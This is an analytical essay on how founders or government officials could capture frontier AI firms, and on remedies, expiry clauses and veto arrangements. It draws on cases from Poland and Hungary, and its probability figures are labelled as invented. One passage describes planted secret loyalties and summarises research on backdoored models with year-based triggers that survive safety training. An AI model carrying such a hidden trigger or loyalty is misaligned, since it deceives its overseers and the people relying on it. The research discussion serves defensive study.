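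The justices left open whether their ruling covers judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. They also distinguished executive powers from those "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. On the same day, in a separate case, they stopped Trump from dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because the court found that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets the ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

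The Federal Reserve's special status rests on its resemblance to two national banks of the early republic, and a board that licenses AI models has no such precedent. Congress might still be able to stop the president from firing members of a body that only inspects models and reports to Congress, but it almost certainly can't do so for a body that can block a release, order a change or fine a firm. Legislators would be safest assuming that the sitting president will control any power to stop or steer an AI firm, whatever the statute calls the body that holds it.

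Writing removal protection into the law anyway may do harm. When the Supreme Court finds a removal clause unlawful, it usually strikes out the clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. Legislators who agreed to a strong AI commission only because it was independent would then have created one that the president controls. Congress could guard against this with a clause ending the commission's powers if a court voids its independence, but firms that disliked the commission would then have a strong reason to challenge that independence in court.

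Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that the powers Congress had already given to such agencies, including the power to judge disputes in-house, pass to the president without any new vote. He mentioned the communications regulator's threat over a late-night host's remarks, and he worried about several agencies acting together. A company might survive one agency's hostile investigation, but perhaps not if a second agency also made a rule against its business practices and a third prosecuted it. AI firms deal with at least as many regulators as broadcasters do.

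Gorsuch also explained why Congress will struggle to take those powers back. A simple majority can grant a power if the president signs the bill. But a president who wants to keep it will veto its repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. This "ratchet effect", as he called it, makes an early mistake in an AI law much harder to correct than to make.

Congress can still make a commission harder to misuse without protecting its members from being fired. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. If a five-member board needed four votes, a president who fired the two opposition members would leave three, too few to act. Whether that is a safeguard depends on what firms may do when the board can't act. If they may release a model unless the board objects, the founders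 would be unchecked. If they need its approval, all releases would stop, and a president could offer to fill the seats in return for favours.

### Expiry dates and renewal votes

To make powers easier to take back, Congress wrote hundreds of laws that let one or both of its houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck this device down, which put nearly 300 such provisions in doubt. One of them had let Congress end a national emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but the resolution now needed his signature. He vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

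A power with an expiry date ends unless Congress renews it, so a president can't keep it by vetoing a repeal. The best American example is the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate senior officials. Congress created the post in 1978 for five years and renewed it twice. It lapsed in 1992, when many Republicans resented the investigation of arms sales to Iran under President Reagan. Congress revived it in 1994, and Democrats then saw Kenneth Starr use it against President Clinton. By June 1999 neither party wanted it, and it expired without a repeal.

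The expiry date worked as intended. Both parties had seen the power in what they considered the wrong hands, and the date let them act on that experience. But the power was a check on officials, who had less to fear once it ended. An expiring veto over AI firms would likewise leave founders with less to fear once it lapsed. The firms would only have to keep Congress busy or divided until the expiry date, rather than persuade it to repeal the veto, and that date might fall in the very year their systems became dangerous.

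If a veto lapsed about six months into each presidential term, every new president would have to ask Congress for it, and legislators would know who would hold the power when they voted. In the calculation above, if Congress turned down half of the would-be abusers, the chance of abuse over five elections would fall from 41% to 23%. An expiry date in the middle of a term would help less, because by then a president who was using the power would be accustomed to it and have allies to defend it.

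Hungary shows how regular renewal by vote can fail as a remedy. The constitution lets the government rule by decree in an emergency, but parliament must consent if the emergency continues. In May 2022 Orbán's government declared an emergency over the war in neighbouring Ukraine. Parliament renewed it repeatedly, usually for about six months at a time, and it was still in force at the 2026 election. Every vote was lawful, but the outcome was never in doubt because the party that wanted the powers held two-thirds of the seats.

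A renewal vote limits an abuser only if he needs the consent of people outside his camp. If Hungary had required a majority of opposition members as well as a majority of the whole house, the emergency would have ended at its first renewal, assuming Orbán's majority had left the rule alone. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote practice often has a similar effect, though senators can change it by simple majority. But under such a rule, the opposition could ask for unrelated favours in return for renewing the veto, and the AI firms would know exactly which votes they needed to buy and by what date.

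## Which kind of capture is easier to undo?

At present, a founder who has broken the law is usually easier to remove than a president who has bent it, because the prosecutors and judges who can act against the founder don't work for him. But a founder who stays within the law can keep control of a firm for longer than most presidents hold office.

It helps to compare the two kinds of capture by how long each lasts, how hard it is to end, and whether the means of ending it survive. The third largely determines the other two. An official can lose office on schedule if he leaves elections and courts alone, but may stay until he dies if he disables them.

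The expected loss from a capture is *p* × *c* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that it happens, *c* the harm it does each year and *D* the number of years it is expected to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials have a 20% chance of capturing a firm and its founder a 5% chance, and that either would do 10 units of harm a year. If voters end the officials' capture after four years and the founder's lasts twenty, the expected loss is 8 units from officials (0.2 × 10 × 4) and 10 from the founder (0.05 × 10 × 20). The founder is then the greater danger, despite being less likely to capture the firm. But if the officials used the firm to tilt elections and stayed in power for sixteen years, as Viktor Orbán's party did in Hungary, the expected loss from officials would rise to 32 units (0.2 × 10 × 16).

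The cost of ending a capture, such as a payoff to the founder, is extra, and so is the risk that the capture returns. If a capture lasts *D* years each time and returns with probability *q* each time it ends, the expected number of captured years is *D*/(1 − *q*). A capture that lasts four years at a time and returns half the time therefore takes up eight years on average.

### How often do countries recover?

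Political scientists have counted how often countries reverse a slide toward autocracy. Reversing such a slide is harder than restoring one misused check on one industry, but no comparable count exists for single checks.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 98 cases in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022 in which a decline in democracy turned around. It counted a turnaround when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total and then rose by at least 0.1, with the rise starting no more than five years after the fall ended. Of all finished declines, 48% turned around, and since the mid-1990s 32 out of 46 (about 70%) did. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country ended close to its old score or above it. The version published in 2025 gives slightly higher shares, 52% overall and 73% for recent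 decades.

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025), in the Journal of Democracy, is much gloomier. It reports that nearly 90% of the recoveries since 1994 failed to last five years. Only Mali and Malawi lasted that long, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Five of the 21 recoveries finished in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Excluding those, two of 16 lasted five years, which is still only about 13%.

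Both findings can be true, because Nord and colleagues measure whether countries regained their democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether the recovery lasted. Nord and colleagues also include many autocracies that became harsher and then milder again, which Bianchi and colleagues leave out. Bianchi and colleagues count a recovery as failed if a country's score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the V-Dem threshold for a new decline. A country that slipped from 0.70 to 0.64 in that time would count as a relapse for them but wouldn't register as a decline in the V-Dem study. So "90% relapse" overstates how many of these countries fell back under anything like a captor's control.

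The article's reasons for relapse are probably more useful here than its percentage. Loyalists of the old government stay in courts and agencies, foreign support for democracy has weakened, and new leaders like to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema of Zambia was jailed on trumped-up charges under the president he defeated in 2021. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but later kept opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. A new president who inherited a way to steer chatbots might be just as slow to give it up.

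Capture also seems harder to undo the longer it lasts. According to V-Dem's *U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief, successful recoveries came on average within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down returned to its old level after a decline of more than ten years. Some of this may be selection, since captors still in office after ten years are the ones who were hard to remove from the start. But entrenchment is probably also a cause, because captors appoint more people and rewrite more rules each year.

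### Poland after 2023

In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) governed for eight years before a coalition under Donald Tusk took office on 13 December 2023. The coalition regained state television within a week. On 19 December the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used the state's rights as sole shareholder to dismiss the boards of state television, state radio and the national news agency. The main news channel went off air the next day while PiS politicians occupied the broadcaster's offices.

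PiS had created a National Media Council in 2016 to appoint those boards, and its allies still controlled it. Sienkiewicz bypassed the council using ordinary company law. The Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of PiS appointees, had ordered the government not to touch the boards, but the government considered the Tribunal unlawfully composed and went ahead. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Warsaw group that had often criticised PiS, had serious legal doubts about the method. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, then vetoed a bill that included money for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let liquidators he chose run them.

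The government recovered Orlen, the oil company that had bought most of the regional newspapers, in much the same way. Mergers had raised the state's stake to 49.9%. Daniel Obajtek, the chief executive behind the newspaper purchase, lost his post in early February 2024, and shareholders appointed a new supervisory board the next day.

None of this needed a new law, so Duda couldn't veto it. Ownership rights are therefore a quick way to reverse a capture, but Tusk's government used the same rights that its predecessor had abused and left them in place for later governments. It achieved much less where it needed legislation. Bianchi and colleagues describe two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, which Duda fought with his veto and the Tribunal's own authority. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the election to succeed him.

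Any government in Tusk's position must either follow every rule, which lets the old government's appointees block it for years, or bypass some rules and set a precedent for the next government. Someone trying to restore a captured check on AI firms would probably bypass some rules, because a year's delay could span several generations of models.

### Hungary after April 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party had the votes in parliament that Tusk lacked. It won two-thirds of the seats in April 2026 even though the electoral system and the media favoured the government, which also made heavy use of state resources, according to Priebus (2026). The day after the vote, OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, noted that this majority allowed Tisza to lawfully overhaul everything Orbán's party, Fidesz, had built.

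Magyar told the president, the chief prosecutor, the head of the supreme court and several others to resign or face removal, as PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* reports. President Tamás Sulyok, whose term ran until 2029, refused. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz absent, for a constitutional amendment ending his term. Sulyok could have asked the Constitutional Court to review the procedure, but Magyar warned that this would trigger impeachment and Sulyok's suspension from office (Pala, 2026, *Hungary's parliament votes to remove Orban-appointed president*). Sulyok signed the amendment and within a week had stepped down, saying he'd had no choice (The Irish Times, 2026, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*).

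The same amendment makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70 and limits members of parliament to twelve years, according to Qazinform's *Hungarian parliament votes to remove president as sweeping constitutional reform begins*. Fidesz had also used a retirement age to force out judges. Sulyok told the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, that the amendment seriously violated the separation of powers. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an amendment like this would have removed an honest president just as easily.

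The government also suspended the news on public radio and television. KSAT's *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026) describes a black screen with an apology for years of lying. The news came back after much of the leadership had gone. Tisza used its majority to dismiss Fidesz's media council. The new council has a president and six members, three nominated by Tisza and three by the opposition, according to ABC Color's *Hungría elige a un profesor crítico con Orbán como jefe del órgano* (2026).

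Those rules are fairer than the old ones, but in September parliament elected all three Tisza nominees and one from the far-right party Our Homeland, then rejected the candidates of Fidesz and its ally. That left two of the three opposition seats empty. Members' terms now end when a new parliament first meets (24hod.sk, *Maďarský parlament zvolil nové vedenie Mediálnej rady*, 2026), so this council can't long outlast the parliament that elected it. The old council's nine-year terms were meant to let it do so.

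By the end of August the state had taken over the assets and rights of several dozen of the public-interest trusts that Orbán had set up. The European Union had made this one of 27 conditions for releasing 16 billion euros, according to PCh24.pl's *Węgry* (2026), which expects lawsuits. The two-thirds rule that protected the trusts did not prevent the takeover because Orbán's successor had two-thirds of the seats.

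Getting the money back will take much longer. During the campaign, Magyar said about 60 billion euros had gone missing. A new authority with police and prosecution powers is looking for it, but its head, Anna Unger, called it naive to expect final verdicts in the big corruption cases within her six-year term (Ziarul de Gardă, *Ungaria începe să vâneze miliardele sistemului Orbán*). Media companies friendly to Orbán have shrunk or closed without any trial because they depended on state advertising, which stopped.

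Hungary's new government regained most of the levers of power within six months of the election, after sixteen years of Orbán's rule. That is far better than V-Dem's ten-year pattern would suggest, but it does not mean that democracy has recovered, and the five-year test in the Journal of Democracy would run until 2031. It also depended on an unusually large majority. With a simple majority, Magyar would have faced Orbán's president, judges and trusts, much as Tusk faced Duda and the Tribunal in Poland. Magyar now has the same power Orbán had to change any rule by himself.

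### How do firms get rid of an entrenched founder?

Elizabeth Holmes is probably the best-documented case of a founder who could outvote all other shareholders and still lost control. She founded Theranos, a blood-testing company, and her special shares gave her nearly all the votes. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that its testing device did not work as she claimed. In 2016 the federal laboratory regulator banned her for two years from running a laboratory, but she remained chief executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused her of fraud in March 2018. She settled by giving up her voting control and accepting a ten-year ban on being an officer or director of a public company. She stepped down as chief executive that June, when prosecutors indicted her. A jury convicted her in January 2022.

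Investors removed Adam Neumann from WeWork, an office-rental company, much faster. He too had enough votes to replace the board, but WeWork was losing money quickly and needed the cash from a stock market listing. When it published its plans in August 2019, investors disliked both the losses and Neumann's dealings with his own company. He stepped down as chief executive on 24 September. SoftBank, the main investor, then offered him a package worth up to about $1.7 billion to give up control, though he eventually got less. Such pressure works only on a firm that needs outsiders' money. It would have worked on most frontier AI firms in 2025, but the record listings of 2026 have made SpaceX and Anthropic much less dependent on that money.

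Shareholder lawsuits tend to restrain founders without removing them. In 2017, days before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify in a suit by Facebook's shareholders, he dropped a plan for non-voting shares that would have let him sell most of his stock and keep control, but he kept the control he already had. A Tesla shareholder sued in 2018 over Elon Musk's enormous pay award and won in the trial court, but Delaware's supreme court restored the award in December 2025.

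Antitrust law targets a firm's market power, so it may leave the founder's votes alone even when the government wins. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller held shares in each of the resulting companies and grew richer. Breaking up a frontier AI firm might still help a lot, since it would create rivals able to audit each other's models. But it would be slow. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Meta in December 2020 and lost at trial almost five years later.

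Insolvency can remove a founder quickly, because creditors' claims come before his shares. Sam Bankman-Fried had nearly complete control of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, and nine days after the first alarming report he signed the company over to a restructuring specialist. A jury convicted him of fraud within a year. But FTX had lost its customers' money, and creditors would have no such grounds to remove a founder who had planted a secret loyalty in a profitable model.

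| Remedy | Example | Time taken | Did the founder lose control? | Would it work if officials were captured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder lawsuit | Musk, Tesla | 7 years | No | Only with independent judges |
| Securities regulator | Holmes, Theranos | About 2½ years | Yes | No |
| Antitrust | Zuckerberg, Meta | 5 years to a ruling | No | No |
| Criminal law | Bankman-Fried, FTX | 1 year to a conviction | He had already lost it | No |
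| Insolvency | Bankman-Fried, FTX | 9 days | Yes | Only with independent judges, and without a state rescue |
| Investors withholding money | Neumann, WeWork | 6 weeks | Yes, for a high price | Mostly |

The table omits competitors because they limit the harm of a capture without removing anyone. They can do this without a court or regulator, but officials can interfere with competition, for example by denying a rival a licence, a contract or permission to buy chips.

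### Remedies that need an honest state

Most remedies against founders need a judge, prosecutor or regulator who doesn't answer to the founder, and this is the main argument that capture by officials is harder to undo. The state can still act against a founder who captures a firm, but if officials capture the state and use it to capture the firm, the people who should stop them may owe them their jobs.

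The remaining checks on captured officials are mostly voters, judges with secure terms, legislators of other parties and foreign governments. Hungary's case shows that these can be enough and that outside money can help, since the European Union's billions gave the new government a reason to act quickly on the trusts. No outside body has comparable influence over the United States. But it does have state governments, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's conversion that no president controls.

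The argument is weaker for mild capture. A founder who makes his chatbot favour his own politics usually breaks no law, so even an honest prosecutor can't charge him, and the bias can last as long as he runs the company. Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook, now Meta, since 2004, under four presidents, without needing to corrupt a regulator. An American official who ordered the same change to a chatbot would probably be violating the First Amendment, and a judge could stop him.

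If capture leads to a violent seizure of power, neither kind is easier to undo. A founder who took over an army through secretly loyal systems would also control the courts and prosecutors, so everything in the table that depends on them would fail. Capture by a founder, like capture by an official, would then be easy to undo only before it succeeded.

### What AI could make permanent

An autocrat's death can give a country the chance to undo his rule. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and three years after his death in 1975 the country had a democratic constitution. An AI workforce that followed one person's instructions could keep following them after he died. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make a set of goals last for an extremely long time. A digital mind can be copied exactly and checked against its copies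 for errors, so it needn't drift from one generation to the next as human institutions do. Their argument assumes AI that can do everything people do, and an institution strong enough to defeat any rival.

AI might also shorten the time available to stop a captor. Suppose a capture has a 15% chance of ending each year until the captor has replaced everyone who could refuse him, and is permanent after that. If replacing them takes ten years, about 20% of captures become permanent (0.85¹⁰). If AI lets him finish in three years, about 61% do (0.85³). These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning, slowing the replacement of soldiers, judges and engineers could matter as much as strengthening each remedy.

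Even an ordinary change of management may no longer be enough to undo capture, because a dismissed founder may have kept a copy of the model. The largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a court that ordered him to delete his copy couldn't be sure there wasn't another. An outgoing president's staff could also keep a copy. Its usefulness would be limited, because running a strong model at scale takes a data centre that somebody would notice, and the copy would fall behind as newer models appeared. It would be most dangerous just after a firm had pulled far ahead of everyone else.

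A hidden loyalty could do more damage because the new managers would keep using the model. When Tusk and Magyar took office, they knew which presidents and judges their predecessors had chosen. Somebody can question or dismiss even the less visible holdovers. The Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi, for example, told KSAT that he mostly blames Fidesz appointees in the bureaucracy when officials ignore his requests for information. Managers who inherited a secretly loyal model might not know that anything was left to remove.

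Further training might not remove the loyalty either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it, taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and nobody knows how well a broader loyalty would survive.

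The surest remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the tampering and retrain it on checked data. For a leading model, that could cost a billion dollars or more, and it works only if somebody kept the old version and knows roughly when the tampering began. A firm's new managers would probably have the old versions unless the founder had deleted them, whereas a new government that inherited an AI system in its tax office would have to ask the supplier for them. Storing dated copies of models and training logs with a body independent of the firm and the government would make recovery cheaper in both cases, but it would also make that body a target for theft.

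## Does adding a public veto to private ones lower the risk?

Founders and officials can each capture a frontier AI firm, so an obvious precaution is to let neither act alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend roughly this for the most dangerous projects. Frontier firms already face private vetoes of varying strength. For example, most boards can refuse a chief executive's plans, and a cloud provider can refuse to run a model. A public veto adds one more party whose consent the firm needs. It helps most if its holder wants different things from the people inside the firm and can't sell that consent.

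### How each veto narrows the choice

The political scientist George Tsebelis compares countries with very different institutions using the idea of a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo (*Decision Making in Political Systems*, 1995). The United States has three, the House, the Senate and the president, while Britain usually has only one, the governing party.

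Suppose a firm lets only selected customers use a strong new model. Access is scored from 0, where nobody outside the firm can use the model, to 100, where anyone can download it, and the current policy is at 30. Each party has a favourite score and accepts any change that brings the policy closer to it.

| Party | Favourite score | Changes it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 70 | Anything above 30 |
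| Government | 50 | Between 30 and 70 |
| Trustees | 40 | Between 30 and 50 |
| Cloud provider | 60 | Between 30 and 90 |
| Security agency | 10 | Anything below 30 |

If the founders decide alone, they can choose any score and will choose 70. If they need the government's consent, only scores between 30 and 70 are possible, and if they also need the trustees', only those between 30 and 50. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo the "winset" of the status quo. An extra veto player can shrink that set or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it, because any change must still satisfy everyone who already had a veto. If the security agency also gets a veto, no change is possible and access stays at 30.

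The cloud provider's veto makes no difference, because the provider would accept every change that the founders, the government and the trustees all want. Tsebelis (2000) calls this the absorption rule, under which a veto player whose views lie among those of the others does not make change any harder. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* gives a short proof. If two parties both prefer a new policy to the current one, their favourite policies are both closer to the new one. Any policy between those favourites is also closer to the new one, so a party that favours it will accept the change too. The argument still works if the parties disagree about several issues at once.

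Counting the parties that must approve a decision can therefore be misleading. A regulator staffed by a firm's former managers may hold a veto and never want to use it. Tsebelis quotes James Madison's argument that the more a second legislative chamber differs from the first, the less likely "sinister combinations" between them become. A public veto over an AI firm should go to someone who doesn't owe their job to the founders and, preferably, doesn't owe it to the president either.

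A party that dislikes a veto may also find a procedure that avoids it. When a right-wing government drew up decrees that President François Mitterrand refused to sign, it passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't block. An AI firm that needed consent to release a model to the public might instead license it privately to a few large customers, unless the law covered that too.

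Whoever makes the proposal has an advantage. If only the founders and the government hold vetoes, the founders can get a score just under 70 by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the government barely prefers that to 30. If the government makes the offer, it gets 50. Once the trustees also have a veto, the founders can get no more than just under 50, and the trustees get 40 if they make the offer. The choice of proposer then changes the score by about 10 points instead of about 20, which illustrates Tsebelis's point that proposing matters less as vetoes leave fewer options.

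The founders of a frontier AI firm propose its models, since their staff build them. An official who can only veto must choose between the proposed model and no model, so he can't easily design one to suit himself. This is the main advantage of giving him a veto rather than the power to direct the firm. But if he can refuse as often as he likes and hint at what he would accept, he is in effect making the proposals himself.

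A veto alone can also be a weak defence. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) cites the Roman historian Livy, who described the tribunes of the common people as objects of contempt because they could only protest by veto while their opponents held executive power. Officials who can only refuse what a firm shows them may be similarly weak if the founders cause harm with models they never submit.

### From 10% to 1.5%, or to 23.5%

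The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over ten years there is a 10% chance that insiders will try to misuse the firm's systems and get past every private check, and an independent 15% chance that the officials who deal with the firm will want to misuse its systems.

| Who can cause misuse? | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders alone | 10% | 10% |
| Insiders and officials, only together | 10% × 15% | 1.5% |
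| Either of them, alone | 100% − (90% × 85%) | 23.5% |

With a true veto, misuse requires abusers on both sides at the same time, and the risk falls from 10% to 1.5%. If officials can instead order the firm to do something, while insiders keep their own control, one abuser on either side is enough. Misuse is then avoided only if both sides are honest, which has a 76.5% chance (90% × 85%). The remaining 23.5% risk is more than twice what it would be if the government had no role. A law that gave officials a veto over releases and also let them appoint the chief executive would probably carry a risk closer to 23.5% than to 1.5%.

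Independence is a generous assumption, because a war scare, or a political movement popular with both founders and officials, could corrupt both groups at once. If there is an additional 5% chance of such a common cause, the risk with a public veto is 5% plus 1.5% of the remaining 95%, or 6.4%. The common cause would also raise the risk without a public veto from 10% to 14.5% (5% plus 10% of 95%), so the veto still more than halves the risk.

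Choosing better officials doesn't help much at that point. Halving their 15% would only reduce the total from 6.4% to 5.7%, because the common cause accounts for 5 points of it. Finding a veto holder whom the same scare or movement is unlikely to reach would help more.

### When officials trade the veto for obedience

A veto lets officials demand something in return for their consent. They could hold up a firm's new model until it changed its chatbot's answers about an election, and the veto would then work like a power to direct the firm. Insiders could also get officials to consent to something harmful by offering a favour, such as a job for an official's ally. If both kinds of bargain are possible, an abuser on either side can get his way, and the risk returns to 23.5%.

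Let *t* be the chance that the veto is for sale. The risk is then 1.5% × (1 − *t*) + 23.5% × *t*, or 1.5% + 22% × *t*. It equals the firm's original 10% when *t* is about 39% (8.5 ÷ 22). If *t* is higher, the public would be safer without the veto.

An honest veto prevents misuse when insiders are abusive and officials aren't, which happens 8.5% of the time (10% × 85%). A veto for sale adds misuse when officials are abusive and insiders aren't, which happens 13.5% of the time (15% × 90%). The break-even point is therefore 8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 13.5), or 39%. A common cause doesn't change it, because misuse then happens under every arrangement.

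The relative danger of the two groups matters a great deal, as the next table shows. It keeps the insiders' chance at 10%.

| Chance that officials are abusive | The veto stops helping if the chance of trading exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 39% |
| 30% | 21% |

If misuse by officials were twice as damaging as misuse by founders, perhaps because it lasted longer, the break-even point would fall from 39% to about 24%. If instead honest officials never sold their consent, abusive insiders would have nobody to buy it from, so a tradable veto would carry a risk of only 15% and the break-even point would rise to 63%.

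Tsebelis leaves such bargains out of his theory. In a footnote he grants that a player may accept a bad change in return for a promise on another issue, but says that allowing for this would make almost any outcome acceptable. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing parliaments, but it ignores the main way a government veto over an AI firm could go wrong.

American officials have already come close to such bargaining. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). The law could in theory force the firm to hand over its technology.

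In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic switched off the strongest version. The stated reason for the order was a report that users could bypass the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, which is a legitimate concern.

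President Trump then ordered a nominally voluntary review in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the review has run without published criteria and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. By mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the review a de facto licensing system.

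Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* suggests firms may see this as a threat, since no statute limits the sanctions and officials need not publish their reasons. A future administration could use the same powers against a firm it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation.

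The conditions exist for an official to trade approval of a release for an unrelated favour, though none of this proves that one has. For illustration, if a month's delay would cost a firm $1 billion and the firm thinks refusing a request has a 50% chance of causing one, it would save money on average by agreeing to any request that costs it less than $500 million, and changing how a chatbot answers political questions costs almost nothing.

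A published standard would make such trades harder. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption long stated the key length at which a product needed review, while the government's own methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants similar thresholds, deadlines and accountability for AI. A firm that had met a published standard could show a court that a refusal of approval was unjustified, so officials would have less to offer in a trade. But somebody must still judge whether a model is dangerous, and a dishonest official can usually find some doubt to justify a refusal.

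Each added veto holder is another person to persuade or pay, which makes a harmful decision more expensive to buy, but also another person a special interest can ask for a concession. Hanson (2014) reports both arguments in *Forging then Taming Leviathan* and thinks the balance depends on circumstances. For a frontier AI firm, the deciding factor is probably money, since a firm that can raise $81 billion in one share sale can easily afford an extra favour.

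### What vetoes do for investors

The best evidence on the effects of vetoes comes from economics, where researchers usually study vetoes that restrain governments. Investors hesitate to build a power station if the government could later seize it or rewrite the tax rules. A leader's promise not to do so is more credible if breaking it requires other people's consent.

*The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz, 2000) scores how hard it was to change policy in as many as 157 countries from 1960 to 1994. The score runs from 0, where a single ruler can change policy at will, toward 1, where change is nearly impossible. For two independent veto holders, Henisz spaces their favourite policies and the status quo evenly along a line and treats all six possible orders as equally likely. In two of the six, the status quo lies between their favourite policies, so they can't agree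 on any change, which scores 1. In the other four, they agree on the direction of change and half the line is open to them, which scores ½. The average is (1 + 1 + 4 × ½) ÷ 6, or ⅔.

The same method gives 0.80 for three independent veto holders, 0.87 for four and 0.90 for five, so the first extra veto accounts for most of the increase. If one party completely controls both the executive and the legislature, the score returns to 0, consistent with the absorption rule. Henisz also adjusts for partial control. For 1990, he lowers the United States' score from 0.83 to 0.76 because a Republican held the White House and Republican presidents had appointed more than two-thirds of the Supreme Court.

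After allowing for other influences, a country whose score was one standard deviation higher grew 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points faster a year, depending on the statistical method. Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, followed telephones and electricity in over a hundred countries back to the nineteenth century and found that obstacles to policy change were an important influence on investment even when both technologies were new. In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, Henisz (2004) found that checks and balances made government spending and revenue less volatile. Productivity growth in Poland and Argentina became steadier after they adopted strong limits on the executive. *Institutions Volatility and Investment* estimates that without this steadier growth, foreign investment in the two countries would have been less than half as large.

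These comparisons are between countries, and countries with working courts and legislatures usually have other advantages. Hanson studied up to 84 countries between 1960 and 2005 and found that checks on rulers had no effect on productivity or capital per worker in poor countries, but helped in advanced economies, particularly with productivity. Hanson's explanation is that poor countries can grow by copying known technology, sometimes with heavy state direction, whereas rich ones depend on invention, where officials are bad at picking winners. Frontier AI development depends on invention about as much as any industry can, which is a good reason to limit an official's say over which models a firm builds.

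The economic evidence supports subjecting officials to vetoes more directly than it supports giving them vetoes over AI firms. A minister who can block any release at his own discretion resembles Henisz's single ruler with a score of 0, even if people inside the firm see his power as a check. His decision to block a release would be more credible as a safety measure if he had to convince someone else, such as a court, before it took effect or soon afterwards.

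### What deadlock costs

Vetoes hold bad policies in place as well as good ones. Tsebelis expects countries with many veto players to keep their existing budget patterns, so Italy continues to run large deficits and Switzerland small ones. Henisz acknowledges this problem too, citing German labour law and Brazil's public finances as cases where checks protected bad policy.

Requiring joint consent can protect whoever has already captured an AI firm. Suppose a founder who controls a firm has planted a secret loyalty in a model that the army uses, and replacing the model requires the consent of both the firm and the government. The founder can then block the replacement, so the loyalty remains. President Duda's vetoes similarly kept his allies' changes to Poland's courts in place. A joint consent rule should therefore cover steps that expand what an AI system can do, but not investigating it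 or shutting it down.

Officials can also abuse the power to shut a system down by using it to punish the firm. A temporary order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would limit that danger. A judge could act faster than the legislature and be harder to bargain with than the minister.

A public veto can also block safety measures. Earlier in 2026, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic wanted to let more companies use its restricted model, Mythos, to repair their own systems. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied. thezvi couldn't tell whether the motive was security or annoyance with Europe, whose officials had been pressing for access for their own important firms. Wider access would have helped defenders but also given attackers more places to steal the model from, so the refusal may have been right. Outsiders couldn't check, because the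 government had no published standard for the decision.

Requiring several consents slows the response to an emergency. Suppose a firm needs three bodies to approve an urgent repair, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering within a day. The chance that all three do is about 73% (0.9³), so the repair would be late more than a quarter of the time. Vacancies make delays more likely, because the same number of votes must then come from fewer members.

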